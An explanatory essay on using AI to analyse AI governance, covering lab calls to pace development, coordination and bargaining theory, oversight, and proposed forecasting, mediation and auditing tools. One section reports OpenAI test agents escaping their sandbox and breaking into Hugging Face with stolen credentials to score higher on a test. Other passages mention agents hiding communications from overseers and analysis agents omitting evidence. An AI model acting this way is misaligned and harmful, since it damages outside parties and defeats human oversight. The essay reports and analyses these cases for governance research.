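# Using AI to analyse the governance of AI, and when human oversight stops being meaningful

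## What does it mean to use AI to study how AI is governed?

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. Scholars and officials have mostly studied it by reading statutes, interviewing the people involved, building economic models and running war games. Researchers, think tanks and AI companies now propose to give part of that work to AI systems, which could map the arguments about a policy, forecast its effects, play rival companies and states in a simulation, or help find the point at which an agreement would break down. This use of AI is recursive, because AI systems would help analyse or design the governance of AI systems. It also matters for human oversight, because an official can still hold the title, sign the decisions and have the legal power to refuse them after a machine has taken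 over the analysis behind each one.

### The calls to slow down

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, illustrates the problems such analysis would have to help with. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how far the company, which makes the Claude models, had automated its own research. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier of AI capability verifiably did the same. They added that one lab could pause immediately on its own, but that this would mostly change which company was in front.

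On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and about 1,337 when Clark reprinted the text in *Import AI 467*. The signers wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI took a similar position in a company statement, saying that AI development may one day accelerate so much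 that the world will need to pace it (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

The people running the race say they would accept a slower one, but the race goes on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the standard explanation in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma between two labs, each must either slow down or carry on. Each would most like to carry on while the other slows, because it then takes the lead. Its second choice is that both slow, its third that both carry on, and its last that it slows alone and loses its place. Each lab does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so both carry on and get their third choice even though they could have had their second. This is a coordination failure, meaning an outcome that is worse for all parties than one they could have reached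 by acting together.

Anthropic's June promise, if sincere, implies a different ranking, because a lab that would slow down whenever its rivals did must prefer a joint slowdown to a solo lead. If every lab has that preference, they are in a stag hunt, in game theory terms, which is a much easier problem. Each lab needs good evidence that the others have slowed, but none needs the threat of a fine to keep to the bargain. However, a single well-funded lab that prefers a solo lead is enough to spoil this. Favaro and Clark did not count on goodwill, pointing out that developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a government can conceal a missile silo, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

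Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved further towards compulsion over the autumn. On 12 September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each lab, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the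 next one, and the government could block training runs or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." It also notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

At least one lab has slowed down on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic also said it would adopt an experimental wait of 14 days before it applies a new frontier model to research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. The difference is a rough measure of how much more caution a lab thinks wise than it thinks it can exercise alone.

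It is also somewhat unclear what the parties would be agreeing to. In June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for going more slowly. The two positions can be reconciled, since a short verified pause differs from an open-ended halt, but negotiators would have to write the difference down. Favaro and Clark had already said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

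### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that bind them to their own advantage. Sacks wrote that a large lab with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had made the related point that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while startups do not.

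Sacks had offered an alternative in September, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He said that labs that want to slow down can do so and stop asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them. This would be a good answer if a lab could slow down alone without losing much, but the labs deny that it can. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that liability alone does not align the incentives. Sacks also disputes the premise that the dangers are large, and is quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* as saying that the fears were "becoming a panic". Anyone who thinks the dangers are small will see competition here rather than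 a coordination failure.

Some people who want strict regulation also suspect the AI companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the June call was not genuine and that a slowdown had "zero chance" because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk did back the direction of Amodei's September essay, though backing an essay commits him to little.

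A rule can enrich the company that proposes it and still be a good rule, so the charge of capture does not remove the coordination problem. How strong the charge is depends on which models the law would cover. Amodei describes the proposal as frontier legislation, and few small firms train frontier models. But a law confined to the frontier would miss smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, a danger that VandeHei and Allen note safety advocates have long raised. If the law covered those models too, the fixed costs Sacks describes would fall on the firms least able to pay them. The companies with the most at stake in where the law draws the line also hold much of the evidence.

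### How a warning travels

Much of the summer's alarm came from an accident. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The test measured cybersecurity skill, and breaking in was a way to score higher. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. According to Nolan, OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had caught it.

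An escalation pathway is the sequence of steps by which an incident or dispute grows into a crisis or conflict. In this case, a test led to an escape, a break-in and a police report, and ended in public embarrassment and demands for new rules. If the credentials had opened a server belonging to the Chinese government, American officials might have spent those days denying, in good faith, an attack that had come from an American company's laboratory.

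The delay was a fault in the reporting chain, the route by which a warning reaches someone who can act on it. The people who had seen the attack worked at Hugging Face, but only people at OpenAI could shut down the test. Amodei's embedded evaluators would shorten such a route from inside the company, since reporting incidents is part of their job. The White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to the November essay.

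### Models, agents and the three roles of AI

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it, and developers train it further to make its answers useful. A chatbot is a language model that a person converses with. An AI agent, like the systems that broke into Hugging Face, is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces an instruction, other software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as new text before it produces the next instruction.

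Favaro and Clark's history of work at Anthropic shows how much the loop matters. From 2023 to 2025, staff copied snippets of code from a chatbot. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and agents now run the code and pass hours of work to other agents. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later, the figure was 12 hours. Governance researchers can likewise go from having a chatbot summarise a bill to having an agent collect the evidence on it, simulate its effects and file the report.

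AI can have three roles in governance. It is the thing governed when a law requires a developer to test a model before release. It is a tool of analysis when an official uses a model to summarise responses to a public consultation, or when researchers use a language model as a simulated actor. A simulated actor plays a company, regulator, state or user in a simulation, such as one of the competing labs in a race game. Before anyone interprets what simulated actors do, the simulation needs a validity check, which tests whether it follows its own rules and matches known outcomes. Finally, AI is a participant in decisions when its output settles a matter or controls what the deciders see. For example, a model might sort incident reports and pass only some of them to a director.

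One family of models already fills all three roles at Anthropic. Amodei's law would govern Claude, and Claude also produced part of the evidence that AI development is speeding up. For one experiment in the June report, Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a human researcher had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human chose better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. As for decisions, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

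The researchers did test the judge for bias. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time, so it does not always favour machines. The test is less informative about errors the judge and the model share because they come from the same model family. The particular difficulty of recursive use is that a single flaw can affect the system under study, the study itself, and the decision that follows from it, so a person who checks one against another may find no disagreement.

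Recursive use differs from recursive self-improvement. A ministry that asks a chatbot to compare two AI bills is using AI recursively without improving any model. It may still have a version of the capture problem. If it asked Claude to assess Amodei's outline, one company would have supplied the proposal, the product being regulated and the analysis.

### Oversight on paper and in fact

Suppose Congress requires AI labs to submit risk assessments. One lab uses an AI system to write most of a long assessment of its new model. The official who receives the assessment signs it without being able to rerun the tests or follow the technical argument.

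The official here is the overseer, the person or body whose job is to supervise an AI system or its developer. The signature is nominal oversight, which exists on paper or in procedure, whether or not it affects outcomes. Oversight is meaningful only if the overseer can understand what is happening, object, and change the outcome in time. This official may well have the legal power to refuse and enough time to use it, but doesn't understand what is happening and so has no grounds on which to object. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, would make things worse, but even a thoroughly suspicious official would not understand enough to object.

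AI could help this official. A tool might pick out the few claims on which the assessment depends, find the test records behind each, and show that one claim does not match its records. The official would then have a reason to refuse and could explain it to a court. A different tool might return a one-page verdict that the model is acceptable, which nobody in the office could check any more than they could check the original assessment. The two offices would look much the same from outside, because each bought an AI system and signed or refused on schedule. The study of governance by AI belongs with the study of failing oversight because buying an AI system can either strengthen an overseer or replace one.

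In its own engineering, Anthropic has faced the choice between using AI to help human reviewers and using it to replace them. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Favaro and Clark say almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and human review of code has become a bottleneck. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. But the bottleneck also gives the company a constant reason to replace human review with automated review. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic's engineers built these systems and can open any file, whereas a regulator would face the same choice from outside the company.

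## What uses have been proposed, and what is the case for them?

Researchers were proposing AI tools for the governance of AI well before this summer's calls to slow down. Miles Brundage, who had previously led policy research at OpenAI, made an early proposal in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*. The essay is undated but probably from late 2024. It mentions "at least one documented case" of language models finding vulnerabilities in real code, which would have been an understatement a year later, and it is not among Brundage's Substack posts from the first half of 2025.

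Brundage wanted people to build adviser, simulator and mediator AIs. An adviser gives advice on a decision, based on the relevant facts. For an important decision, the user can buy more computation so that the model reasons for longer or answers many times. A simulator is given a situation and the parties to it, and describes several ways events might unfold, ideally including some that contradict the decision-maker's assumptions. A mediator takes confidential information from both sides of a negotiation and proposes the best compromise it can find, by criteria both sides agreed on beforehand. Brundage called these uses speculative and claimed only that AI can help with AI governance by "more than zero".

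An AI adviser could give a government blunt, specific advice. The interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* gives the example of a government that wants a vaccine quickly. The adviser points out where the effort is going wrong and which changes would speed it up, such as replacing one official with another or cancelling a regulation. Each recommendation is a separate prediction, so the advice has the advantage of being easy to dispute. However, the person receiving the advice may well be the official it recommends replacing.

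### Tools for forecasting and agreement

In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought proposed a much larger programme in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper about risks that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It covers epistemic tools, which help people see what is coming (forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophy); coordination tools, which help them agree (automated negotiation, treaty verification); and tools for particular risks, such as AI systems that do safety research or screen for dangerous pathogens.

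Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on such tools, and that the right share could later exceed half. They did not calculate the 30% figure. They argued that the area was under-explored, that it could direct a great deal of future machine labour, and that many people can build tools in parallel, whereas people doing political work compete for a few means of influence.

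Forethought followed this up in February 2026 with *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series of 19 designs. The designs closest to governance are in its *Design sketches* (2026), on tools for strategic awareness, and its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | A question in ordinary language, such as how good British AI will be in two years | Several precise versions of the question, with probabilities and an explanation |
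| Scenario planner | A situation and a proposed action | Statistics and turning points from hundreds of simulated futures |
| Open-source intelligence | A news story and a database on the people and organisations in it | Their likely motives, and hidden facts that the story suggests |
| Facilitator | Private interviews with 3 to 300 people | A map of their disagreements and a proposal, revised as they object |
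| Negotiator | Each party's wishes, through an AI delegate | A proposed deal and an account of the trade-offs |
| Arbitrator | A contract and both sides' evidence | A reasoned judgement, with appeal to humans for a larger fee |
| Institutional checker | An institution's internal records and public statements | Mismatches between them, without the records themselves |
| Confidential auditor | One party's private data and some agreed questions | Answers, and a statement of how good the access was |
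| Charter analyser | A constitution, treaty or company charter | Ways to abuse the rules, and safer wording |

The charter analyser is the clearest example of using AI to analyse the governance of AI. If it were given Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement, it might report that a developer could avoid the limit by calling each new model an update of the old one, and suggest a definition based on what the model can do.

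Some of these designs are much closer to working than others. Forethought considers current forecasting systems comparable to strong human forecasters, though their calibration is inconsistent. A basic scenario planner is easy to build, but one AI system acts as "game master" and decides what follows from each simulated actor's move, so a bias there would affect every result. A scenario about 2030 can't be checked until then, and whether language models can stand in for real companies and governments needs to be tested by experiment. Confidential auditing seems the hardest, because the most useful versions need to be extremely reliable.

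Some of this now has government backing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, plans in *Scaling Trust* (2025, revised February 2026) to pay for open-source tools, basic research and a public contest with multi-million-pound prizes. The aim is to develop AI agents that can negotiate for their users and bind themselves to the result. Such an agent would turn its user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, negotiate a joint policy with other agents, choose or invent a protocol to carry it out, and give the user a report they can check.

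### Watching the people in charge

Ozzie Gooen's *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* proposes that AI monitor the conduct and communications of executives and politicians, among other inputs, and flag those who seem to be lying or taking bribes. Everything else would stay private, even from the human evaluators who check that the AI is working.

Gooen also described how regulators could raise standards gradually. They would begin with tight limits on AI development and demanding standards of conduct. AI companies would use their skill at building AI to make governance tools that help them meet those standards, and regulators and auditors would adopt some of these tools. The regulators would then review the evidence, perhaps relax a few limits, and repeat the process. Gooen accepted that this needs independent auditors with an adversarial mandate, since otherwise the companies could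 fool the regulators or themselves.

Gooen had superhuman standards in mind, such as 99.99% reliability against corruption or lying. To be 95% confident of a failure rate below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. A tester could offer software 30,000 bribes in an afternoon, which would be impossible with a human executive. This is an advantage of AI overseers over human ones, although the test would measure only the software's reliability, not that of the company using it.

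One reader objected that rulers depend on thousands of bureaucrats, who supply most of their information and keep some terrible ideas from being carried out, and that this check would disappear if AI did their work. Gooen doubted that large bureaucracies make leaders behave better, and said the proposal was to augment governments, perhaps with more staff than now. I am somewhat sceptical of that last point, because governments don't usually buy software in order to hire people.

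### Which tasks to hand over

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, which deals with a similar problem because Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Courts that cannot judge the technical merits can still require the agency to consider the whole record and give its true reasons. The public can also comment on proposed rules.

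Caputo would let an AI system research and propose the capability level at which a company must evaluate a model comprehensively, though an accountable human might still accept or reject the proposal. An AI could also decide where to send a limited number of red-teamers, who test a system by trying to make it misbehave, and a human would approve large shifts. The weak point is the requirement to give reasons, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any decision, including reasons that played no part in the decision. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to monitor a model's written reasoning and inspect its internal workings, and so learn more about its reasons than courts learn about an agency's. Until they can, the accountable human may be in the same position as the official who signs a risk assessment without being able to follow it.

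The Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, has mostly asked questions. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, published on 7 May 2026, it asks how effectively AI can govern AI systems, and where humans have an advantage or are legally or morally required to stay involved. It asks what hotlines states and companies would need in a crisis, whether between states, between companies, or between a company and a state. It also asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, that really tests the decisions of lab leaders, boards and governments.

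The institute can see data inside a frontier lab that outside researchers cannot, and it promises to publish some of that data. It also expects its work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep Anthropic working for humanity's benefit. But its researchers have the handicap of studying their own employer. The questions the institute is asking also show that even Anthropic does not claim to know how well AI can govern AI.

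### Cheap analysis for slow institutions

The simplest argument for all these tools is that AI develops faster than governments act. Anthropic notes that AI capabilities can advance in months, while regulation, insurance and infrastructure take years to respond. Faster analysis would help officials respond sooner. It would also allow work that is impractical now. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine a tool that searches a huge range of possible agreements and estimates how each potential coalition would view each one.

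The investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face tested this argument, because investigators had far too much to read. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), which summarises the inquiry by Redwood Research and METR, reports that the material included 1.2 million cache entries and roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators used analysis agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to study what OpenAI's agents had done. The analysis agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. The major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

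Faster reading did not remove the need for time-consuming checking, and it could not replace access to the records, which only the company could grant. More analysis would not obviously have helped Congress either, since the people arguing about Amodei's proposals disagreed over how large the dangers are and whom the rules should favour.

Some slow analysis is also valuable in itself. When Forethought announced its designs in *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience of scenario planning replied that the main value of such planning often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If a computer generates the options instead, those people lose practice, and nobody with local knowledge is there to suggest one it missed. This objection applies much less to routine reading.

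The argument is strongest for an office that already has the records and the authority but too few people to read them. Forethought gives the good example of American inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within and already have legal access to their files. An AI tool could go through the documents an agency has withheld from the public and check whether each claimed exemption applies. An inspector could then verify the suspicious cases by hand.

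### Old models against a new one

Training an AI model takes much more computing power than running a copy of it, so when a lab finishes the first model of a new generation, it can run a great many copies of the previous generation to check it for signs of danger. Brundage described this as "old AIs can gang up on new AIs". A lab could also train some of the older models to detect deception, which might give them an edge over a newer model that is better at most other things.

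Using many copies of an old model does help with flaws that a single copy sometimes catches. If the model has a 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw each time it looks, and the looks are independent, the chance of missing it in all 500 looks is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so if the model cannot recognise the flaw at all, all 500 copies will miss it. And if each look also has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, about half the reports that reach the staff will be wrong, so somebody has to be able to tell which reports are right.

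The picture of one new model surrounded by older ones is also out of date. MINT Research reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the July incident, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Brundage had recognised that a lab can also run many copies of an unsafe model once it has trained it. His argument also depended on a sizable fraction of the world's computing power going to this sort of defence, and he wanted more work on how to bring that about. Inspecting a new model earns a lab nothing directly, so labs will tend to use their computing power for other things unless somebody requires inspection.

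### Small speed-ups, and tools that need no permission

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that bringing a useful tool forward by even a short time can matter a great deal if it puts a protective capability ahead of the dangerous one it protects against. They do not claim that anyone can gain decades. The gain may be only weeks or a few months for the most profitable tools, whose makers are already in a hurry, and many months or even years for neglected ones.

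For example, suppose that AI will be able to find flaws in a widely used kind of software in month 20 and repair them automatically in month 22. Speeding up the repair tool by three months would put the defence before the danger. If the repair tool were due in month 30, the same speed-up would not change the order. Nobody knows the actual gap. Someone who thinks the defence is equally likely to come at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it should estimate a one in eight chance that a three-month speed-up changes the order. Those odds are quite good for a small team if the danger is grave.

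They suggest several ways to do it. A team can collect examples for a model to learn from, or build a benchmark that developers can use to check whether a negotiation tool is improving. It can write the software around an existing model so that the tool works as soon as the next model is good enough. It can also persuade companies to reserve computing power for the purpose, or deal with obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a bad interface or public distrust of the product.

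However, AI capabilities protect people only once they are used. Brundage gives the example of pandemics, where AI can design better vaccines, but they will not stop a very contagious disease if nobody can distribute them fast enough. Governance tools have the same problem, as Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses do. A treaty verifier that exists in month 20 gives no protection until month 40 if no foreign ministry trusts it before then.

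The argument I find most attractive is that a team can usually build such a tool without anyone's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often takes broad agreement. This addresses the labs' predicament, since no lab loses its lead when a charity builds a better forecaster. The argument works very well for forecasters and charter analysers, which one party can use alone, but less well for mediators and verifiers. Although one team can write a mediator, both labs have to accept its use, and a verifier needs the cooperation of the party with something to hide. People with worse intentions can also build tools without permission.

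### A mediator for two labs

Suppose Lab A is ahead of Lab B, and they are discussing a deal in which A delays its next training run and B accepts safety rules it would otherwise refuse. A would accept a delay of up to four months, and B needs at least three. Any delay between three and four months would suit both, but neither wants to reveal its limit. If A admits that it would accept four months, for example, B will ask for all four.

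*LLMs as trusted mediators* proposes using a language model to mediate between Anthropic and its rivals. The proposal is an untested sketch that its human author wrote with Claude Opus 4.5, so an Anthropic model drafted much of the case for it. Both labs in a negotiation first inspect and approve the mediator's code and instructions. Each then encrypts its true position and sends it to a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program even from the computer's owner and lets outsiders verify which program is running. The mediator compares the two positions and returns either terms or "no deal". If there is no deal, it deletes everything.

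The proposal uses a language model because real positions would contain exceptions and conditions. For two numbers, a simple rule is enough. If A's reported maximum is at least as high as B's reported minimum, the result is the midpoint between them. The table shows how many months better each lab's result is than its true limit.

| A reports | B reports | Result | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
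| 4 | 3 | 3.5 months | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.2 | 3 | 3.1 months | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.9 months | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 | 3.8 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

The mediator finds the deal if both labs are honest, but each lab does better by misreporting if the other is honest. If both misreport, they can lose a deal they would have reached by being honest.

A does not know B's limit, so it has to weigh a better deal against the risk of no deal. Suppose A thinks that B's minimum, b, is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, and expects B to report it honestly. If A reports r, they reach a deal whenever b is no more than r, and A gains 4 − (r + b)/2. Counting no deal as zero, A's expected gain is (4r − 0.75r²)/6. This is highest when r is about 2.67 months, which gives A an expected gain of 0.89 months, compared with 0.67 if it reports its true limit of 4 months.

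B has the same reason to exaggerate in the other direction. Suppose B is equally uncertain about A, and each lab allows for the other's exaggeration. In the standard equilibrium, where neither lab can do better by changing its strategy, A reports about 3.17 months and B reports 3.5. The mediator returns "no deal", and the labs go back to racing.

A cleverer mediator cannot fully solve this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about bargaining between two parties who each have a private limit and cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Under standard assumptions, no procedure can secure every deal that would benefit both parties unless one of them expects to lose by taking part or money comes in from outside. In the example, months of delay take the place of the price. The theorem holds however intelligent the mediator is, and for procedures with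 any number of rounds, in any language, because of a result called the revelation principle: any procedure in which people lie can be replaced by one that has the same outcomes and in which honesty is their best strategy.

A mediator can give labs a reason to report honestly, but to do so it has to turn down some good deals. With the same uncertainty as before, both labs do best to report honestly if the mediator announces a deal only when their limits overlap by at least a month and a half, and sets the delay at one month plus a third of the sum of the two reports. A and B would then truthfully report four and three months. Because their limits overlap by only one month, the mediator would have to tell them that there was no deal, even though it could see that there was one. If it announced the deal anyway, later labs would learn to exaggerate.

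That rule is the best available in this example. It loses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the ones with the least to gain, so it keeps 84% of the total benefit on average. A mediator with its own interests could do worse. In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2024), the mediator knows neither side's private information and profits only if they trade, by keeping the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. A company that sold mediation to AI labs might likewise care about more than the best deal for its clients.

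Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, mediation will sometimes reward misreporting. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps in cases that are hard to identify. The 84% gives some support to the hope that mediation can still be worthwhile. I am more doubtful that the labs would fail to notice when lying helps them, because Forethought's design gives each party an AI delegate to choose its negotiating strategy, and the delegate could do the calculation above at once.

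Verified inputs change the result because the theorem depends on private information. If the mediator could confirm that A's limit was four months, A could not claim 3.17. A limit is partly a preference, which documents cannot prove, but some of the facts behind it can be checked, such as when the next training run is due, how much computing power A has booked and how long its money will last. If such facts show that A's limit is between 3.5 and 4.5 months and B's is between 2 and 3.3, a delay of 3.4 months suits both labs whatever their exact limits are. The theorem then no longer applies, because a deal certainly exists. The mediator can propose that delay without asking either lab for its limit, so neither has an opportunity to lie about it.

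In this case, the confidential auditor is more useful than the negotiator. In Forethought's design, the auditor searches a party's data, asks for documents that seem to be missing, answers the agreed questions, reports whether anyone seemed to be distorting its conclusions, and then deletes the data. But a lab could forge the records, perhaps with AI, so Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. Forethought also says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today.

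Cryptography helps with only part of this. ARIA wants agents to be able to prove that they have deleted what they promised to delete, which would make labs more willing to open their files. Its February revision dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core part of the research, although an appendix on the subject remains. This seems a pity, because secure hardware can prove that the mediator ran the right program on the number A submitted, but not that the number was correct.

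The labs' reports are also less secret than they seem. If A reports four months under the simple rule and is told 3.5, it can work out that B reported three. If the labs can try again after a failure, A can start at one month and raise its number until they reach a deal. *LLMs as trusted mediators* suggests telling the parties how close they came, which would make this easier. Once they have a deal, A still has a reason to train in secret during the delay, so the labs would also need inspections and penalties.

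### Collusion, threats and lock-in

The same mediator would be running a cartel if the labs submitted prices instead of months of delay. Forethought lists price-setting, crime rings and coup plots among the things that confidential coordination could enable, and warns about AI companies colluding against the rest of society. Even the original bargain is a private agreement between competitors to hold back a product, which a competition authority would want to know about. Keeping the labs' limits secret but publishing the final terms would help. However, some of the technology could make oversight harder. ARIA lists steganographic communication, which can hide the true nature of an interaction from an overseer, among the abilities that could give AI agents an advantage over humans.

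Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warned in 2025 that coordination tools could help cliques gain and keep power. Cliques already recognise and act on shared interests more easily than the public does, so better tools could in principle help the public catch up. But the tools may be expensive to run, and Forethought expects them to favour the wealthy by default.

Commitment tools create a different danger. Suppose a lab threatens to publish a dangerous model unless its rivals accept its terms. The rivals might ignore the threat, because carrying it out would hurt the lab too. But if the lab hands the decision to an automatic system that nobody can stop, the rivals have to take the threat seriously. The first lab to commit has the advantage, so every lab has a reason to hurry. If two labs make incompatible threats before either hears of the other's, their systems may carry out both. Vaintrob and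 Cotton-Barratt describe this as a race to extort opponents.

They also worry that people will lock in certain choices before they are wise enough to choose well. An agreement is valuable partly because the parties cannot easily leave it, and automatic enforcement makes leaving harder. If a treaty defined dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and developers then found a way to train them with much less, an AI enforcer could keep enforcing the old limit. The parties could include an expiry date or a way to amend the treaty, but either would give them a way out and weaken the commitment.

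Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, that society may need some of these tools to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely, and that people could use them to organise against cartels and plotters. The last point is right, but a coup needs only a few people to coordinate once, so a great many others would need to have the tools already to resist it.

Forethought also thinks that somebody will build these technologies anyway, and that careful people should influence which versions come first. This is a fair reason to work on safer designs, but a much weaker one to speed up coordination tools in general, which Forethought does not recommend. It calls general acceleration "somewhat fraught" and says it is not yet confident which versions are best.

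Finally, Forethought argues that some tools offer little scope for misuse, such as transparent facilitation and widely deployed charter analysis. This seems right for facilitation, because a group can see how a transparent facilitator reached its proposal. For charter analysis, the claim depends heavily on wide deployment. Forethought warns that if only a few people have the tool, they could use the weaknesses it finds to capture an institution or stage a coup. A team that builds a charter analyser without needing anyone's permission still cannot ensure that a parliament uses one before those who would misuse it.

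## Can AI map the arguments and forecast what AI policies will do?

An official who wants AI to help choose between AI policies needs a map of what experts disagree about and a forecast of what each policy would change. Researchers have drawn such maps by hand. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, charted the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI and put them into software that could take probability estimates. Mapping by hand is slow, so each map includes few people's views and soon goes out of date.

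### From an argument to a network

Valentin Meyer (2025) tried to use language models for this work in the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. In the introduction, Meyer estimates that building one model by hand takes experts dozens of hours, and suggests that AI systems at the level of GPT-4 and Claude 3 might be able to do it instead.

Meyer's system, AMTAIR, turns a written argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a claim that may be true or false. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each node also has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the nodes that point to it, so a claim with three possible causes needs eight probabilities.

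As Meyer explains in the chapter *AMTAIR*, the language model first uses phrases such as "leads to" and "depends on" to write an indented outline of which claims support which. A person can correct the outline before software turns it into a list of questions, such as how likely unsafe deployment is if labs are racing. The language model then answers the questions from the text, copying any number the author gives and choosing one itself where the author only writes "likely". Where the text offers nothing, the software uses the least committal value, which is 50% for a yes-or-no claim.

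To compare policies, the user changes whichever probability a policy would affect and recalculates. Meyer's example starts from the work of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who argues that AI systems might seek power and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. In Meyer's version, developers deploy a misaligned system with probability 0.7. Compulsory safety certification lowers that to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe falls to about 1.2%. Nearly all of this result comes from Meyer's assumption, based on regulation in other fields, that certification would be 80 to 90% effective.

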